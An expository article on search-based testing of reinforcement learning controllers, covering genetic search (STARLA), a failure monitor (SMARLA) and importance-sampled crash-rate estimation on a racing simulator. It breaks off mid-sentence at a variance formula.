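# Search-based fault finding in reinforcement learning agents for automated driving and manufacturing

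## Learned controllers, faults and search

Search-based testing treats finding software failures as an optimisation problem. An algorithm proposes a test, a simulator runs it, and a score for how close the program came to failing guides the choice of the next test. Engineers first used the approach on ordinary software. Researchers now also apply it to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which learn their behaviour by trial and error instead of being programmed line by line. The field is young. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) covers 18 papers from 2018 to early 2023, more than half of them from the last year or so of that period.

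### Learning to park and learning to schedule

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action, and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward.

For a car that has to park itself, the state is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, such as the car's position, heading and speed and the positions of the parked cars on either side. The agent usually receives only part of the state as its observation, perhaps a dozen distance readings and its own speed. Several times a second, it chooses an action, which is a steering angle and some pressure on the accelerator or brake. The designer might award 100 points for ending inside the bay, and deduct 1,000 for hitting something and a little for every second that passes. An episode is one complete attempt, from the starting position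 until the car has parked, hit something or run out of time.

The policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. Where the agent picks from a fixed list of actions, the network gives each one a probability and the agent takes the likeliest. The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function that assigns a reward to each step, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after a given action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return from time *t* is

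$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A factory task can be set up in the same way. In job shop scheduling, every job is a fixed sequence of operations, every operation needs a particular machine, and a machine handles one operation at a time. The usual aim is to finish the last job as early as possible. Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026), in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, trained an agent on a version in which new jobs arrive at random and machines break down as they wear. The agent observes where the jobs stand and which machines are free, and its action is the next operation to start. A mask removes impossible choices, such as sending work to a broken machine. The finishing time is known only at the end of the episode,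 so a reward based on it alone gives the agent no guidance before then. Hoss, Schelling and Klarmann (2025), in *A Production Scheduling Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Real-World Constraints*, describe earlier work that solved this with a reward at each step based on how long machines stand idle.

Agents make many errors while learning by trial and error, so most training takes place in a simulator. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) presents a driving system that turns recordings of real traffic into interactive simulated worlds and trains a driving policy inside them. But simulators leave things out. Hoss and colleagues complain that many scheduling studies simplify the plant to stay comparable with older methods, and the classical version of the problem ignores breakdowns and transport between machines. An agent can therefore do well in simulation and fail on the shop floor. Some failures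 in simulation are also caused by the simulator rather than the agent.

### Where learned controllers are in use

The clearest commercial use of reinforcement learning in driving is driver assistance. In March, the Chinese supplier Momenta (2026) announced that a model trained with reinforcement learning would enter mass production that year in FAW Toyota cars such as the bZ5. In April, Momenta (2026) put a successor, R7, into mass production. R7 uses reinforcement learning inside a world model, a learned simulator that predicts how a scene will develop. The company says more than 800,000 vehicles on the road use its technology, but that figure covers all its systems, not only those trained this way.

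Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentions reinforcement learning as one technique in a separate onboard layer that checks every path its driverless taxis plan, and as something that realistic simulation makes possible. It does not say that reinforcement learning produced the whole driving system.

Research has gone further than the products. Wang reports that the *DriveZero* policy, with a search over actions added at run time, scored higher on the nuPlan planning benchmark than a replay of the human drivers' actions. Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, in *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, released agents that learned to drive purely by self-play, in which copies of the same policy share the simulated road. These are benchmark results, and neither source reports a fleet running on its policy.

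Some process plants already use learned controllers. Yokogawa (2023) reported that an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Japan had formally adopted a reinforcement learning controller for a distillation column after a field test of almost a year, and Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that the controller is still in daily use. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several reinforcement learning agents directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator of the plant and connected them to the plant's control system so that the existing safety functions would still apply. Detailed evaluation was still under way at the time of the announcement.

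Trials and deployments are harder to tell apart in factories. The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025) covered a pilot on a production line of the electronics maker Longcheer. By April 2026, AGIBOT (2026) was describing its robots there, which load tablets into test fixtures, as a mass-production deployment that combines reinforcement learning with other methods. But Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) calls a six-day run of eight robots on a Longcheer tablet line in June 2026 "prototype validation". Learned job shop scheduling remains largely a research subject. Nearly all the performance figures for the commercial systems come from their vendors.

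### Fault, failure and hazard

AGIBOT reports a success rate above 99% and an output of about 3,000 units per shift. If the rate applies to single units, it allows up to 30 failures a shift. That may be acceptable when a tablet misses its fixture, but it would not be for a car, because the consequences of failure differ. Testers therefore distinguish three terms.

A fault is a defect in the policy. For example, the parking agent may have learned to swing its nose wide to the left before it straightens, which usually does no damage. A failure is a bad outcome in a particular episode, such as when the agent makes this swing and scrapes a car parked over the line on its left. A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm to people or equipment. A child walking behind the reversing car is a hazard even if the policy has no fault, and a failure can involve little hazard, as when the agent gives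 up halfway into an empty bay.

In ordinary software, an engineer can often trace a failure to a faulty line of code. A neural network has no such line, so testers have to infer its faults from the failures they observe. A thousand failing tests may all come from one fault, such as a tendency to swing wide. The cause can also lie outside the network, when training works as intended but the objective is wrong. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that lands a spaceship and hits the ground too fast because its reward puts too much weight on a quick landing.

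Other equipment may be in place to stop an agent's failure from causing harm, such as the plant's safety functions at Fadhili and the path-checking layer in Waymo's cars. A simulation that contains only the agent can measure how the agent fails, but not how dangerous the complete installation is, because that also depends on the other equipment.

A high average reward is weak evidence against rare failures. Suppose the parking agent runs 10,000 episodes, scores 100 points in 9,990 of them, and crashes in the other ten, scoring −1,000 in each. Its average is 98.9. A more careful agent that never crashes but parks a little more slowly might average 98. Training that maximises the average therefore favours the agent that crashes. A larger crash penalty would reverse the ranking here, but to set it the designer would need to know roughly how often crashes happen, and training would still include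 few examples of the situations that cause them.

Momenta says its model has already encountered the one-in-ten-thousand situations of real roads many times in simulation. This can be true only of situations the simulator produces, so a tester still has to find out how the agent behaves in the rest.

Testing also needs an oracle, a rule that decides what counts as a failure. For the spaceship, the oracle could check that the craft landed without crashing or running out of fuel. Some tasks have no obvious oracle, since nobody can say exactly how much thrust is correct at a given moment. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by checking how the agent's behaviour changes between runs. For example, if gravity doubles, the agent should use more thrust. Breaking such a relation reveals a fault, but an agent that satisfies it may still be faulty.

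### What a search can vary

Most simulators for reinforcement learning have two basic functions, one that resets the world at the start of an episode and one that advances it by a step after each action. A test can interfere through either function. Gross and colleagues built their testing tool by wrapping both, partly because the usual interfaces have no way to set the initial conditions of an episode.

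When the environment resets, a search can change the starting configuration, such as the width of the parking bay, the car's approach angle, or the jobs already waiting in the factory. A few numbers are enough to specify each test, and the agent then runs undisturbed.

A search can add disturbances at each step of an episode. Gusts of wind, a slipping wheel or a machine breakdown change the environment, while sensor noise changes only what the agent observes. For example, an agent landing a spaceship fires the engine too late if its altitude reading is too high. With one disturbance per step, the search has to choose 200 numbers for a 200-step episode, which is far harder than choosing three numbers for a starting configuration.

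The search can also vary the behaviour of other actors. Waymo gives the example of a car that suddenly cuts across three lanes of a freeway. Replaying a recording of that car is a poor test because the recorded traffic does not respond to the agent. In a closed-loop simulation the other vehicles do respond, so the search has to vary more general properties, such as how aggressively they drive or when they begin a manoeuvre.

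A search can also use recorded episodes. It can resume an earlier run from the middle, change some of the actions, or join the first half of one episode to the second half of another. Recordings of near misses work well for this. A spliced episode may describe something that could never happen, so a tester has to run the agent again to confirm the failure.

Giving the search more freedom also makes it easier to produce impossible tasks, which are not valid tests. If a parking bay is narrower than the car, every agent fails, so the failure is not evidence of a fault in the agent being tested.

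### Random testing, hill climbing and genetic algorithms

Random testing draws test configurations without guidance. It is easy to run in parallel. If the draws follow a stated distribution, the share of failing tests also estimates the failure rate under that distribution, which guided methods do not do by themselves. However, random testing needs many tests to find rare failures. With a failure rate *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an agent that fails once in 1,000 episodes, 1,000 random tests find no failures 37% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 tests to bring that down to 5%.

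Guided methods need a fitness function, a score that separates a near miss from a comfortable pass. For parking, a natural choice is the smallest clearance between the car and any obstacle during the episode, with lower values closer to failure. Hill climbing starts from one test, changes it slightly, and keeps the change if the score moves towards failure. It repeats this until no small change helps. The method needs little computation, but it can stop at a test that scores closer to failure than similar tests and still passes, while a real failure lies elsewhere. The usual remedy is to restart from a new random point.

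A genetic algorithm works on a whole population of tests. As Mazouni and colleagues describe it, the algorithm makes new tests by combining and mutating existing ones, runs the policy on each to get its fitness, stores those that the oracle marks as failures, and selects the next population. It repeats these steps until the test budget runs out.

In an invented example, the car is 1.8 m wide, and the tester allows gaps of at least 2.5 m between the neighbouring cars. Each layout has three settings.

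| Layout | Gap | Starting angle | Starting distance | Smallest clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.9 m | 5° | 6 m | 40 cm |
| B | 2.5 m | 10° | 6 m | 18 cm |
| C | 2.8 m | 25° | 3 m | 22 cm |
| D (gap from B, the rest from C) | 2.5 m | 25° | 3 m | 7 cm |
| E (D with a changed angle) | 2.5 m | 28° | 3 m | 0 cm, contact |

Selection drops A, which has the largest clearance, and keeps B and C. Combination takes the narrow gap from B and the steep, close approach from C to produce D, in which the car comes within 7 cm of a collision. Mutation then changes the starting angle by three degrees to produce E, in which the car touches its neighbour, so the search has found a failure after five simulator runs. The gap leaves 35 cm on each side of a well-centred car, so E is probably a valid test, though a careful tester would check that some other controller can park from the same start.

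Hill climbing from B could easily have missed this. The gap is already at its lower limit, and with six metres of approach the agent may be able to correct any small change of angle. If no small step reduces the 18 cm, the search stops there. Combining B and C avoided this problem because their difficulties came from different settings and added up. Where difficulties do not add up, combining two hard tests can just as well produce an easy one.

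The choice of score can mislead the search. A narrow gap reduces clearance for every driver, so this search would favour narrow gaps whether or not the agent had a fault. It would discard a layout that made the agent stop in the middle of the aisle and never park, because the stopped agent keeps a large clearance. A guided search also does not directly yield a failure rate, because it picks tests that look likely to fail.

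Several later methods build on these moves. Fuzzing quickly makes small changes to earlier tests, falsification searches for an input that breaks a formally stated requirement, and a surrogate model predicts a test's result with little computation, so the simulator runs less often.

### What the tester can see

In the parking example, the tester chose a layout, watched the simulation and measured the clearance, without looking inside the agent. This is black-box access, and it works for any controller, learned or not.

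A tester who has the training log can also use the episodes from which the agent learned. Layouts in which the agent still crashed late in training are promising starting points for a search, and the logged episodes can be used to train a surrogate model without extra simulation runs. But the log covers earlier versions of the policy, and later training may have removed some of the faults it shows or introduced others.

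White-box access lets the tester read the network's structure and weights, and so calculate how a small change in the observation shifts the choice of action, or how narrowly the network ranked one action above another. It also allows formal verification, which tries to prove that a policy always satisfies a property. ProVe, one such tool in the review by Mazouni and colleagues, splits the range of possible observations into ever smaller regions until it can determine which action the network ranks highest in each. It then reports the share of the range in which the network violates a stated rule. ProVe needs no model of how the world responds to an action, but it can only check rules about single decisions, such as never steering left when an obstacle is close on the left, and a crash often results from many decisions that each look reasonable.

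A method can need different levels of access to the agent and to the simulated world. Deep statistical model checking, also in the review, treats the policy as a black box but requires a formal, executable model of the task. Another method treats both the policy and the simulator as black boxes. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past results to choose the next test.

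In industry, what a tester can see may depend on the contract. A carmaker that buys its driving model from a supplier, as FAW Toyota does from Momenta, may see only the model's inputs and outputs unless the supplier agrees to share more.

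## Cart-pole and mountain car: a genetic search over whole episodes

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) presents STARLA, a method that uses a genetic algorithm to combine whole recorded episodes, whereas the invented parking search combined starting layouts. STARLA cuts two episodes at points where the agent was in a similar situation, swaps their endings, and looks for combinations that end in failure. Joining two recordings takes almost no time, while a detailed driving simulator is slow. However, a joined episode may describe something the agent would never do.

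STARLA, developed with funding from General Motors, is designed for testers who have an agent's training log but cannot inspect its network, as when the agent comes from a supplier. Besides the log, the method needs the score the agent gives to every available action. It also assumes a short, fixed list of actions and an agent that always picks the same action in the same state. A parking agent that sets a continuous steering angle would not meet these requirements unless its designer divided the steering into a few positions.

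### Two small tasks

The STARLA paper tests its method on cart-pole and mountain car, two small benchmarks that stand in for driving and robotics. Neither contains traffic, cameras or machinery, but both are fast enough that the experiments could run many thousands of episodes.

In cart-pole, a pole stands on a cart that moves along a track. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. At each step the agent pushes the cart left or right and earns one point if the pole is still up. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart is more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 200 steps have passed.

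In mountain car, an underpowered car sits in a valley and has to rock back and forth to reach the top of the right-hand hill. The agent accelerates left, accelerates right or coasts, and loses a point for each step, up to a limit of 200. The paper adds a danger to the standard task by ending the episode with the lowest possible reward, −200, if the car crosses the left border.

### Functional faults and low rewards

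The STARLA paper distinguishes two kinds of bad episode. A functional fault is an episode that reaches a state that violates a safety requirement. A reward fault is an episode whose total reward is at or below a chosen threshold. Both terms describe failures rather than defects in the policy. STARLA searches only for functional faults, which in these tasks are episodes where the cart or the car crosses a forbidden border.

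Functional faults and low rewards can occur separately. If the cart drifts over the border at step 190 with the pole upright, the agent has committed a functional fault but still earned about 190 of the 200 possible points. The paper gives a similar example from driving, in which a car arrives early because it ignored a stop sign. If the pole falls at step 30 in the middle of the track, the reward is only 30, but the paper counts this as normal operation because it does no damage.

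The cart-pole reward is the same whether the cart crosses the border or the pole falls, so training gives the agent no special reason to avoid the border. *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (Zolfagharian, 2024), a doctoral thesis by STARLA's first author, describes a second cart-pole agent that trained for 70,000 steps instead of 50,000. Its average reward was 193, compared with 124 for the agent in the STARLA experiments, but it still crossed the border in 99 of 1,000 test episodes.

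### Grouping states the agent rates alike

STARLA starts with a population of episodes made by running the trained agent from random starting states. The main experiments used 1,500 episodes for each task. Some already fail.

To join two episodes, the method needs a point where they match, and exact matches are rare. The cart-pole data contained about 250,000 different states. STARLA therefore groups states that the agent rates alike. Both agents used deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the total future reward *Q(s, a)* of taking action *a* in state *s*. STARLA sorts each estimate into a numbered bucket of width *d*, by dividing it by *d* and rounding up:

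$$b(s,a) = \lceil Q(s,a)/d \rceil$$

Two states belong to the same group if their bucket numbers match for every action.

If *d* = 1 and the agent rates left at 41.3 and right at 42.7 in one state, those ratings round up to 42 and 43. Ratings of 41.9 and 42.2 in another state round up to the same pair, so the two states share a group. The idea is that a tester can treat two states as interchangeable if the agent's ratings for them are nearly the same.

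The authors also say that the agent chooses the same action throughout a group, but the formula does not guarantee this. The agent pushes right in a state where it rates left 41.3 and right 41.8, and pushes left in a state where those ratings are reversed, yet both states fall in the same group because all four ratings round up to 42. States with similar ratings can also differ physically, but the authors checked the groups that appeared in their failure rules and found little variation in position, velocity and angle within each group.

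### Three fitness signals

The search gives every episode three scores and tries to lower all of them. The first is the total reward of the episode *e*:

$$f_1(e) = \sum_{t} r_t$$

This signal, called reward loss, helps if the designer's reward penalises dangerous behaviour, for example by deducting points when a car comes close to other vehicles. It helps less in cart-pole, because the lowest rewards go to episodes in which the pole falls quickly.

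The second score uses a predicted probability of a functional fault, Pr_f[*e*]:

$$f_2(e) = 1 - \Pr\nolimits_f[e]$$

The prediction comes from a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. Its input is a list of yes-or-no entries recording whether the episode visited each group of states. The list omits the order of the visits because including it made the predictions only slightly more accurate.

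The third score measures how certain the agent was of its choices. At each step it takes the probability of the chosen action *aᵢ*, subtracts the probability of the runner-up, and averages the result over the episode's |*e*| steps:

$$f_3(e) = \frac{1}{|e|} \sum_{i=1}^{|e|} \left( P(a_i \mid s_i) - \max_{a \neq a_i} P(a \mid s_i) \right)$$

A low value means that a small change could have made the agent choose a different action. Such an episode may be safe, but it is a good one to alter.

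The bucket width strongly affects the predictor. The cart-pole forest was trained on 70% of 2,111 episodes, about a third of which were faulty, and tested on the rest.

| Bucket width *d* | Groups of states | Accuracy in cart-pole |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 195,073 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 15,206 | 92% |
| 1 | 1,035 | 97% |
| 10 | 48 | 79% |
| 100 | 4 | 77% |

With very narrow buckets, the forest does no better than a rule that calls every episode safe, which would be right about 65% of the time. Very wide buckets put safe and dangerous states in the same group. The chosen width for cart-pole was *d* = 1. In mountain car, accuracy was 99% over a wide range of widths, and the chosen width of *d* = 500 gave 93 groups. That many groups is strange, because total rewards in mountain car lie between −200 and 0, so buckets that wide should put almost every state into one group. It suggests that the network's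 estimates were far from any reward the car could earn, although they can still identify situations that the network treats alike.

The high accuracy is also weak evidence that the forest can predict failures. A complete episode includes its last state, which in a faulty episode is usually the border crossing, so the forest is mostly recognising failures that have already happened.

### Joining, changing and selecting episodes

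For crossover, STARLA draws a few episodes at random, chooses one as a parent, favouring better scores, and picks a random step in it. It then looks for another episode that visits a state in the same group as the state at that step, and swaps the two episodes' remaining steps from that point on. If no episode matches, it starts again with a new parent.

Suppose that in episode A the cart is 1.0 units right of the centre at step 60, and the agent later recovers. In episode B the cart is 1.3 units right of the centre at step 45, the agent rates its actions the same way as it did at step 60 of A, and the cart eventually crosses the right border. STARLA can join the first 59 steps of A to episode B from step 45 onwards. The joined episode ends in B's failure, and creating it requires no simulation.

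The agent might never produce this run. A real cart does not jump 0.3 units in one step. Even without the jump, the agent might push left in A's state although it pushed right in B's, and the run would then take a different course. A joined episode can violate the task's physics, the agent's policy, or both. Matching by group makes this less likely but does not prevent it.

Mutation is more reliable but takes more computation. STARLA changes the state, such as the pole's angle, at one step of an episode and runs the agent in the simulator from there, so everything after the change is real behaviour. In a driving task, the change might add specks of dust to the camera image or alter the weather. STARLA ran an average of 128 mutated episodes per search in cart-pole and 139 in mountain car.

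The search selects episodes with MOSA, an existing algorithm for searches with many objectives. MOSA gives the top rank to the best episode on each score and ranks the rest by how many other episodes beat them, fewest first. One episode beats another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. An archive stores each episode that passes the threshold on at least one score. The search ends when it has met all three thresholds or after ten generations.

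The archive therefore also accepts episodes that are not functional faults. The cart-pole threshold for total reward was 70, so an episode in which the pole fell at step 50 would enter the archive even if the cart stayed near the centre.

### Replaying the candidates

After the search, STARLA replays the candidate episodes in the simulator. It sets the simulator to each episode's first state, lets the agent act, and compares each action with the recorded one. If they differ, STARLA shows the agent the recorded state instead of the simulator's current state. If the agent then picks the recorded action, the replay continues; otherwise, STARLA discards the episode. It keeps only episodes that pass this check and end in a failure when replayed.

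The authors defend the substitution by arguing that real sensors are noisy and that the swapped states were very similar. In 94% of the deviations in cart-pole and 99% in mountain car, the cosine distance between the two states was below 0.25. This is weak evidence of similarity, because cosine distance compares the direction of two vectors and ignores their length. In mountain car, position is usually many times larger than velocity. On the raw values, the cosine distance is less than 0.01 between a car at −0.4, near the valley floor and moving slowly right, and a car at −1.1, close to the border at −1.2 and moving slowly left.

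A failure that needed a substitution is more like a failure under sensor noise than one in an undisturbed run, so a careful tester would report failures with and without substitutions separately.

### Failures found against random testing

STARLA was compared with random testing at equal numbers of executed episodes, counted in two ways. The first count leaves out the initial random runs, on the assumption that a supplier has provided them or that they come from a cheap simulator before tests on real hardware. The second includes the 1,500 initial runs in the test budget and adds the failures among them to STARLA's total. The table shows averages over 20 searches and 100 random samples.

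| Task | Initial runs | Episodes executed | Failures, random testing | Failures, STARLA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | free | 5,441 | 1,789 | 2,367 | 32% |
| Cart-pole | counted | 6,941 | 2,291 | 2,861 | 25% |
| Mountain car | free | 2,948 | 390 | 466 | 19% |
| Mountain car | counted | 4,448 | 591 | 657 | 11% |

All four differences are statistically significant but modest. Most of the search's candidates were not confirmed as failures. The average cart-pole search produced 5,313 candidates, so even if every confirmed failure came from this group, fewer than half were confirmed. In mountain car, at most 17% were confirmed, compared with a 13% failure rate among random episodes. The archive's loose entry rule probably explains some of the unconfirmed candidates, and impossible joins may explain some of the others.

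The random failure rates, 33% in cart-pole and 13% in mountain car, are a bigger limitation. Random testing can find failures that common without a guided search. According to the paper, functional faults are expected to be far rarer in real agents, which would affect the method as well as the comparison. If an agent failed once in 1,000 episodes, the 1,500 initial runs would contain one or two failures, and the forest would have almost nothing to learn from. Its accuracy in cart-pole dropped when the training set had fewer than 670 episodes.

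To make up for a shortage of failures, STARLA adds episodes from the agent's training, 611 of them in cart-pole. These come from earlier versions of the policy, so STARLA favours later episodes, picking the *i*-th of *n* with a probability proportional to *i*. *DreamTest* (2026), a paper on searching over starting configurations, identifies such outdated failure labels as a threat to evaluations in this field. It also identifies a threat in searches that start from known failures and then replay them. Its remedy is to rerun each configuration with the final agent and count only new failures. STARLA replays its final candidates, but its forest still learns from the old labels. Joined episodes also inherit their endings from earlier ones, so many of the 2,367 failures in cart-pole may show the same fault.

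Computing time can also differ when the number of episodes is equal. A search took 89 minutes on average in cart-pole and 65 in mountain car. If a random cart-pole episode takes a tenth of a second, 53,400 of them would fit in 89 minutes, and about 17,600 would fail. The STARLA paper acknowledges that random testing may do better where simulation is fast. Its argument for STARLA depends on the simulator being slow, and the experiments did not include a slow simulator.

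### What the failures have in common

A long list of failing episodes is hard to use, so decision trees were trained to describe when the agent fails. One cart-pole rule classifies an episode as faulty if it visits two groups of states and never visits a third. In the first two groups, the cart is close to the right border and the pole leans strongly to the right. In the third, the cart is on the right but still has room, and the pole is nearly upright. When the cart is near the border and the pole is leaning, the agent has to push right to save the pole, which takes the cart over the border. To avoid this, it would have to let the pole fall or act earlier.

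The rules had a median precision of about 99% in cart-pole and 96% in mountain car. But the faulty examples came from STARLA and the safe ones from ordinary random runs, so a decision tree could score well partly by distinguishing episodes found by search from random ones. A fairer test would apply the rules to new random runs, some faulty and some safe.

### Objections and replies

In their review, Mazouni and colleagues doubt that STARLA's mutated episodes stay realistic. They also point out that the search checks its results against the agent only at the end, so it may spend its effort on episodes that could never be confirmed. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same trade-off, in which the search avoids running the policy but every faulty episode must then be validated against it. The thesis keeps the late check on the grounds that simulation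 takes a lot of computation and the mutations are small and realistic. The low share of confirmed candidates suggests that the concerns of Mazouni and colleagues were justified.

A deeper problem, in the reviewers' view, is that STARLA builds its groups from recorded episodes, so a new episode may contain states that belong to no known group and have no entry in the forest. Zolfagharian and colleagues found on average eight new groups in mountain car, against 93 known ones, and 209 in cart-pole, against 1,035. They reply that the predictor was accurate anyway, and that a tester can retrain it when new groups appear. This is reasonable for common failures, but rare failures are more likely to pass through states that nobody has recorded.

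The reviewers also object that the method has many parameters and that a tester has to design new mutations for each task. A user must choose the bucket width, a threshold for each score and the size of the initial population. Zolfagharian accepts the point about tuning and leaves automating it to future work. Future work also includes retraining for unseen states, trials on more complex systems, and a combination with curiosity-driven testing, which would steer the search towards rarely visited states.

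### SMARLA, a monitor built on the same groups

The groups of states are also useful after testing. In *SMARLA*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and Briand (2023) used them in a monitor that watches a running agent and warns of a coming safety violation. At each step, the monitor records which groups the episode has visited so far, and a random forest estimates the probability that the episode will end in a violation. Because it uses only the beginning of the episode, this forest makes a true forecast. The disagreement among its trees gives a confidence interval, and the monitor raises an alarm when the upper end of the interval reaches 50%. When the agent enters a state outside all known groups, the monitor ignores that state. The thesis mentions stopping the agent as a more cautious option.

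Zolfagharian tested the monitor on 1,000 random episodes per task. It predicted all 99 border crossings in cart-pole, with 11 false alarms, and all 132 in mountain car, with 2 false alarms. On average, the warning came at step 41 in cart-pole and step 21 in mountain car, with most of the episode still to run.

The thesis added a third task, a simulated three-lane highway with other cars, where an episode lasts at most 30 steps. The monitor predicted 40 of 59 collisions, on average three steps before they happened, and raised 46 false alarms. It used only whether an episode had visited each group. Counting the visits instead made the predictions late in an episode more accurate but increased the false alarms to 67.

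## Race-track driving: finding and counting rare crashes

Random testing found failures quickly in the STARLA experiments because the agents failed often. At a failure rate *p*, random testing takes on average 1/*p* episodes to find one failure, which is 100,000 episodes for an agent that crashes once in 100,000.

A series of tests without a failure also proves less than it seems to. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate still compatible with *n* passes in a row is the one that brings the chance of such a record, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, down to 5%:

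$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 episodes without a crash, the true rate could still be 3 in 1,000.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of driving 100 million miles faultlessly. By the 3/*n* rule, the company would need 300 million miles without an accident to show that the car is good enough. The researchers, then at DeepMind, proposed to test mainly in situations where the agent is likely to fail, and to correct the measured failure rate for this selection.

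### The driving task

The driving experiment used TORCS, a car-racing simulator. Each test configuration is a track, described by 12 numbers that give the positions and curvatures of points along it. A generator draws these numbers at random and rejects any track that crosses itself. The agent drives alone. It observes 15 numbers about its position, its speed and the track nearby, and earns reward for speed along the centre of the track. Hitting a wall ends the episode with a large penalty and counts as a failure.

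The researchers deliberately made failures rare. Each agent trained for about 270,000 episodes, on tracks with sharper turns than the test tracks, which cut the failure rate about twentyfold. During tests the agent always took its most likely action instead of sampling one, which roughly halved the remaining rate. Crash rates for the five agents tested ranged from one in 200 episodes to one in 2,700, with a median of one in 1,000.

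### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

A predictor that picks out dangerous tracks has to learn from crashes. Collecting 100 of them from the median agent would take about 100,000 new episodes. But earlier versions of the agent crashed more often, and the training log already contains their crashes. Uesato and colleagues trained a small neural network on the last 150,000 training episodes to estimate the probability of a crash from the track and the stage of training. Training the network took about five minutes and needed no new simulation. Indago and DreamTest, two later search methods, build on the same idea.

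The approach works best if the same tracks stay difficult as the agent improves. In the ideal case, the probability of a crash on track *x* by version θ of the agent splits into two factors:

$$f(x,\theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta)$$

Here *g* describes how hard the track is and *h* how weak the agent is. Suppose an early version crashes on 20% of tracks with a chicane (a quick left-right bend) and 2% of gentle tracks, while the final agent crashes on 0.2% and 0.02%. The early version produces 100 times as many crashes per episode, and these crashes rank the tracks correctly. The predictor's estimate of the final agent's crash rate may be far off, but this does no harm if the relative risks are right.

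The split fails when training replaces one fault with another. An early version of the agent might crash in chicanes because it steers too late. Further training might correct the steering but also teach the agent to drive faster, so it crashes at the end of long straights. The log would contain few crashes of the new kind, and the predictor would direct the search to the wrong tracks. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones.

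### Finding one crash

To find a crash, the search draws 1,000 random tracks, and the agent drives only the one with the highest predicted risk. If the agent doesn't crash, the search draws another 1,000. Predicting a track's risk takes far less computing than driving it. Drawing new tracks each time limits the effect of a wrong prediction about any one track, though with a perfect predictor the fastest method would be to drive the single most dangerous track repeatedly.

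| Average number of episodes to find a crash | Lowest of five agents | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 200 | 1,000 | 2,700 |
| Search with the predictor | 3 | 5 | 11 |

In the median case, the search needed 198 times fewer episodes. Finding a crash took 1.1 minutes instead of 2.7 hours, and the search was still about 27 times faster when the time to train the predictor was included. Smaller pools of candidates made the search slower, and the median rose to 23 episodes when there were 100 tracks to choose from instead of 1,000.

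Rerunning the configurations that caused failures in training is simpler, but it did not help here because fewer than 20 of the training tracks could also have come from the test distribution, and none of those produced a failure. The predictor evidently generalised, as it had to, from sharper tracks to ordinary ones.

The advantage was larger on a second task, in which a simulated humanoid has to stand without falling. The median agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, and the search found a fall in 33 episodes. These figures measure how quickly the search finds a failure, but not how many kinds of failure it can find.

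### Estimating how often the agent crashes

When the predictor selects the tracks, the median agent crashes about once in five episodes, compared with about once in 1,000 on ordinary tracks. Importance sampling, a statistical method, corrects for this kind of selection.

Let *P(x)* be the probability of track *x* in the ordinary distribution, and *f(x)* the chance that the final agent crashes on it. The failure rate is the sum of *P(x)f(x)* over all tracks. If the tester draws tracks with different probabilities *q(x)*, multiplying and dividing by *q(x)* leaves the sum unchanged:

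$$p = \sum_x P(x)\,f(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)$$

The right-hand side is an average over tracks drawn from *q*, in which each crash counts with the weight *w(x) = P(x)/q(x)*. The tester therefore runs *n* tracks from *q*, records *Cᵢ* = 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and computes

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,C_i$$

If the search draws a type of track 40 times too often, each crash on it counts as one fortieth of a crash. The estimate is unbiased (right on average over many repetitions) as long as every track on which the agent can crash has a nonzero chance under *q*.

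In the following invented example, the true failure rate is 1% × 2% + 1% × 8%, or one in 1,000.

| Track | Share of ordinary tracks | Crash rate | Share of tests, good predictor | Weight | Share of tests, poor predictor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hairpin | 1% | 2% | 40% | 0.025 | 80% | 0.0125 |
| Chicane | 1% | 8% | 40% | 0.025 | 0.1% | 10 |
| Other | 98% | 0% | 20% | 4.9 | 19.9% | 4.9 |

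With the good predictor, 1,000 tests produce about 8 crashes on hairpins and 32 on chicanes. The raw crash rate is 4%, 40 times the true rate. Weighting each crash by 0.025 corrects for this and gives an estimate of 40 × 0.025 / 1,000, or one in 1,000. This is about as precise as an estimate from 40,000 random tests.

The poor predictor has overlooked the danger of chicanes. In 1,000 tests, the agent drives only about one of them, and in 92% of such series it never crashes on a chicane. The estimate then rests on about 16 hairpin crashes and comes out near one in 5,000, five times too low. In most of the remaining series there is a single chicane crash, which counts 10 and pushes the estimate to about one in 100. The average over many series is still correct, but the variance is eight times that of random testing. The reason is visible in the formula for the variance:

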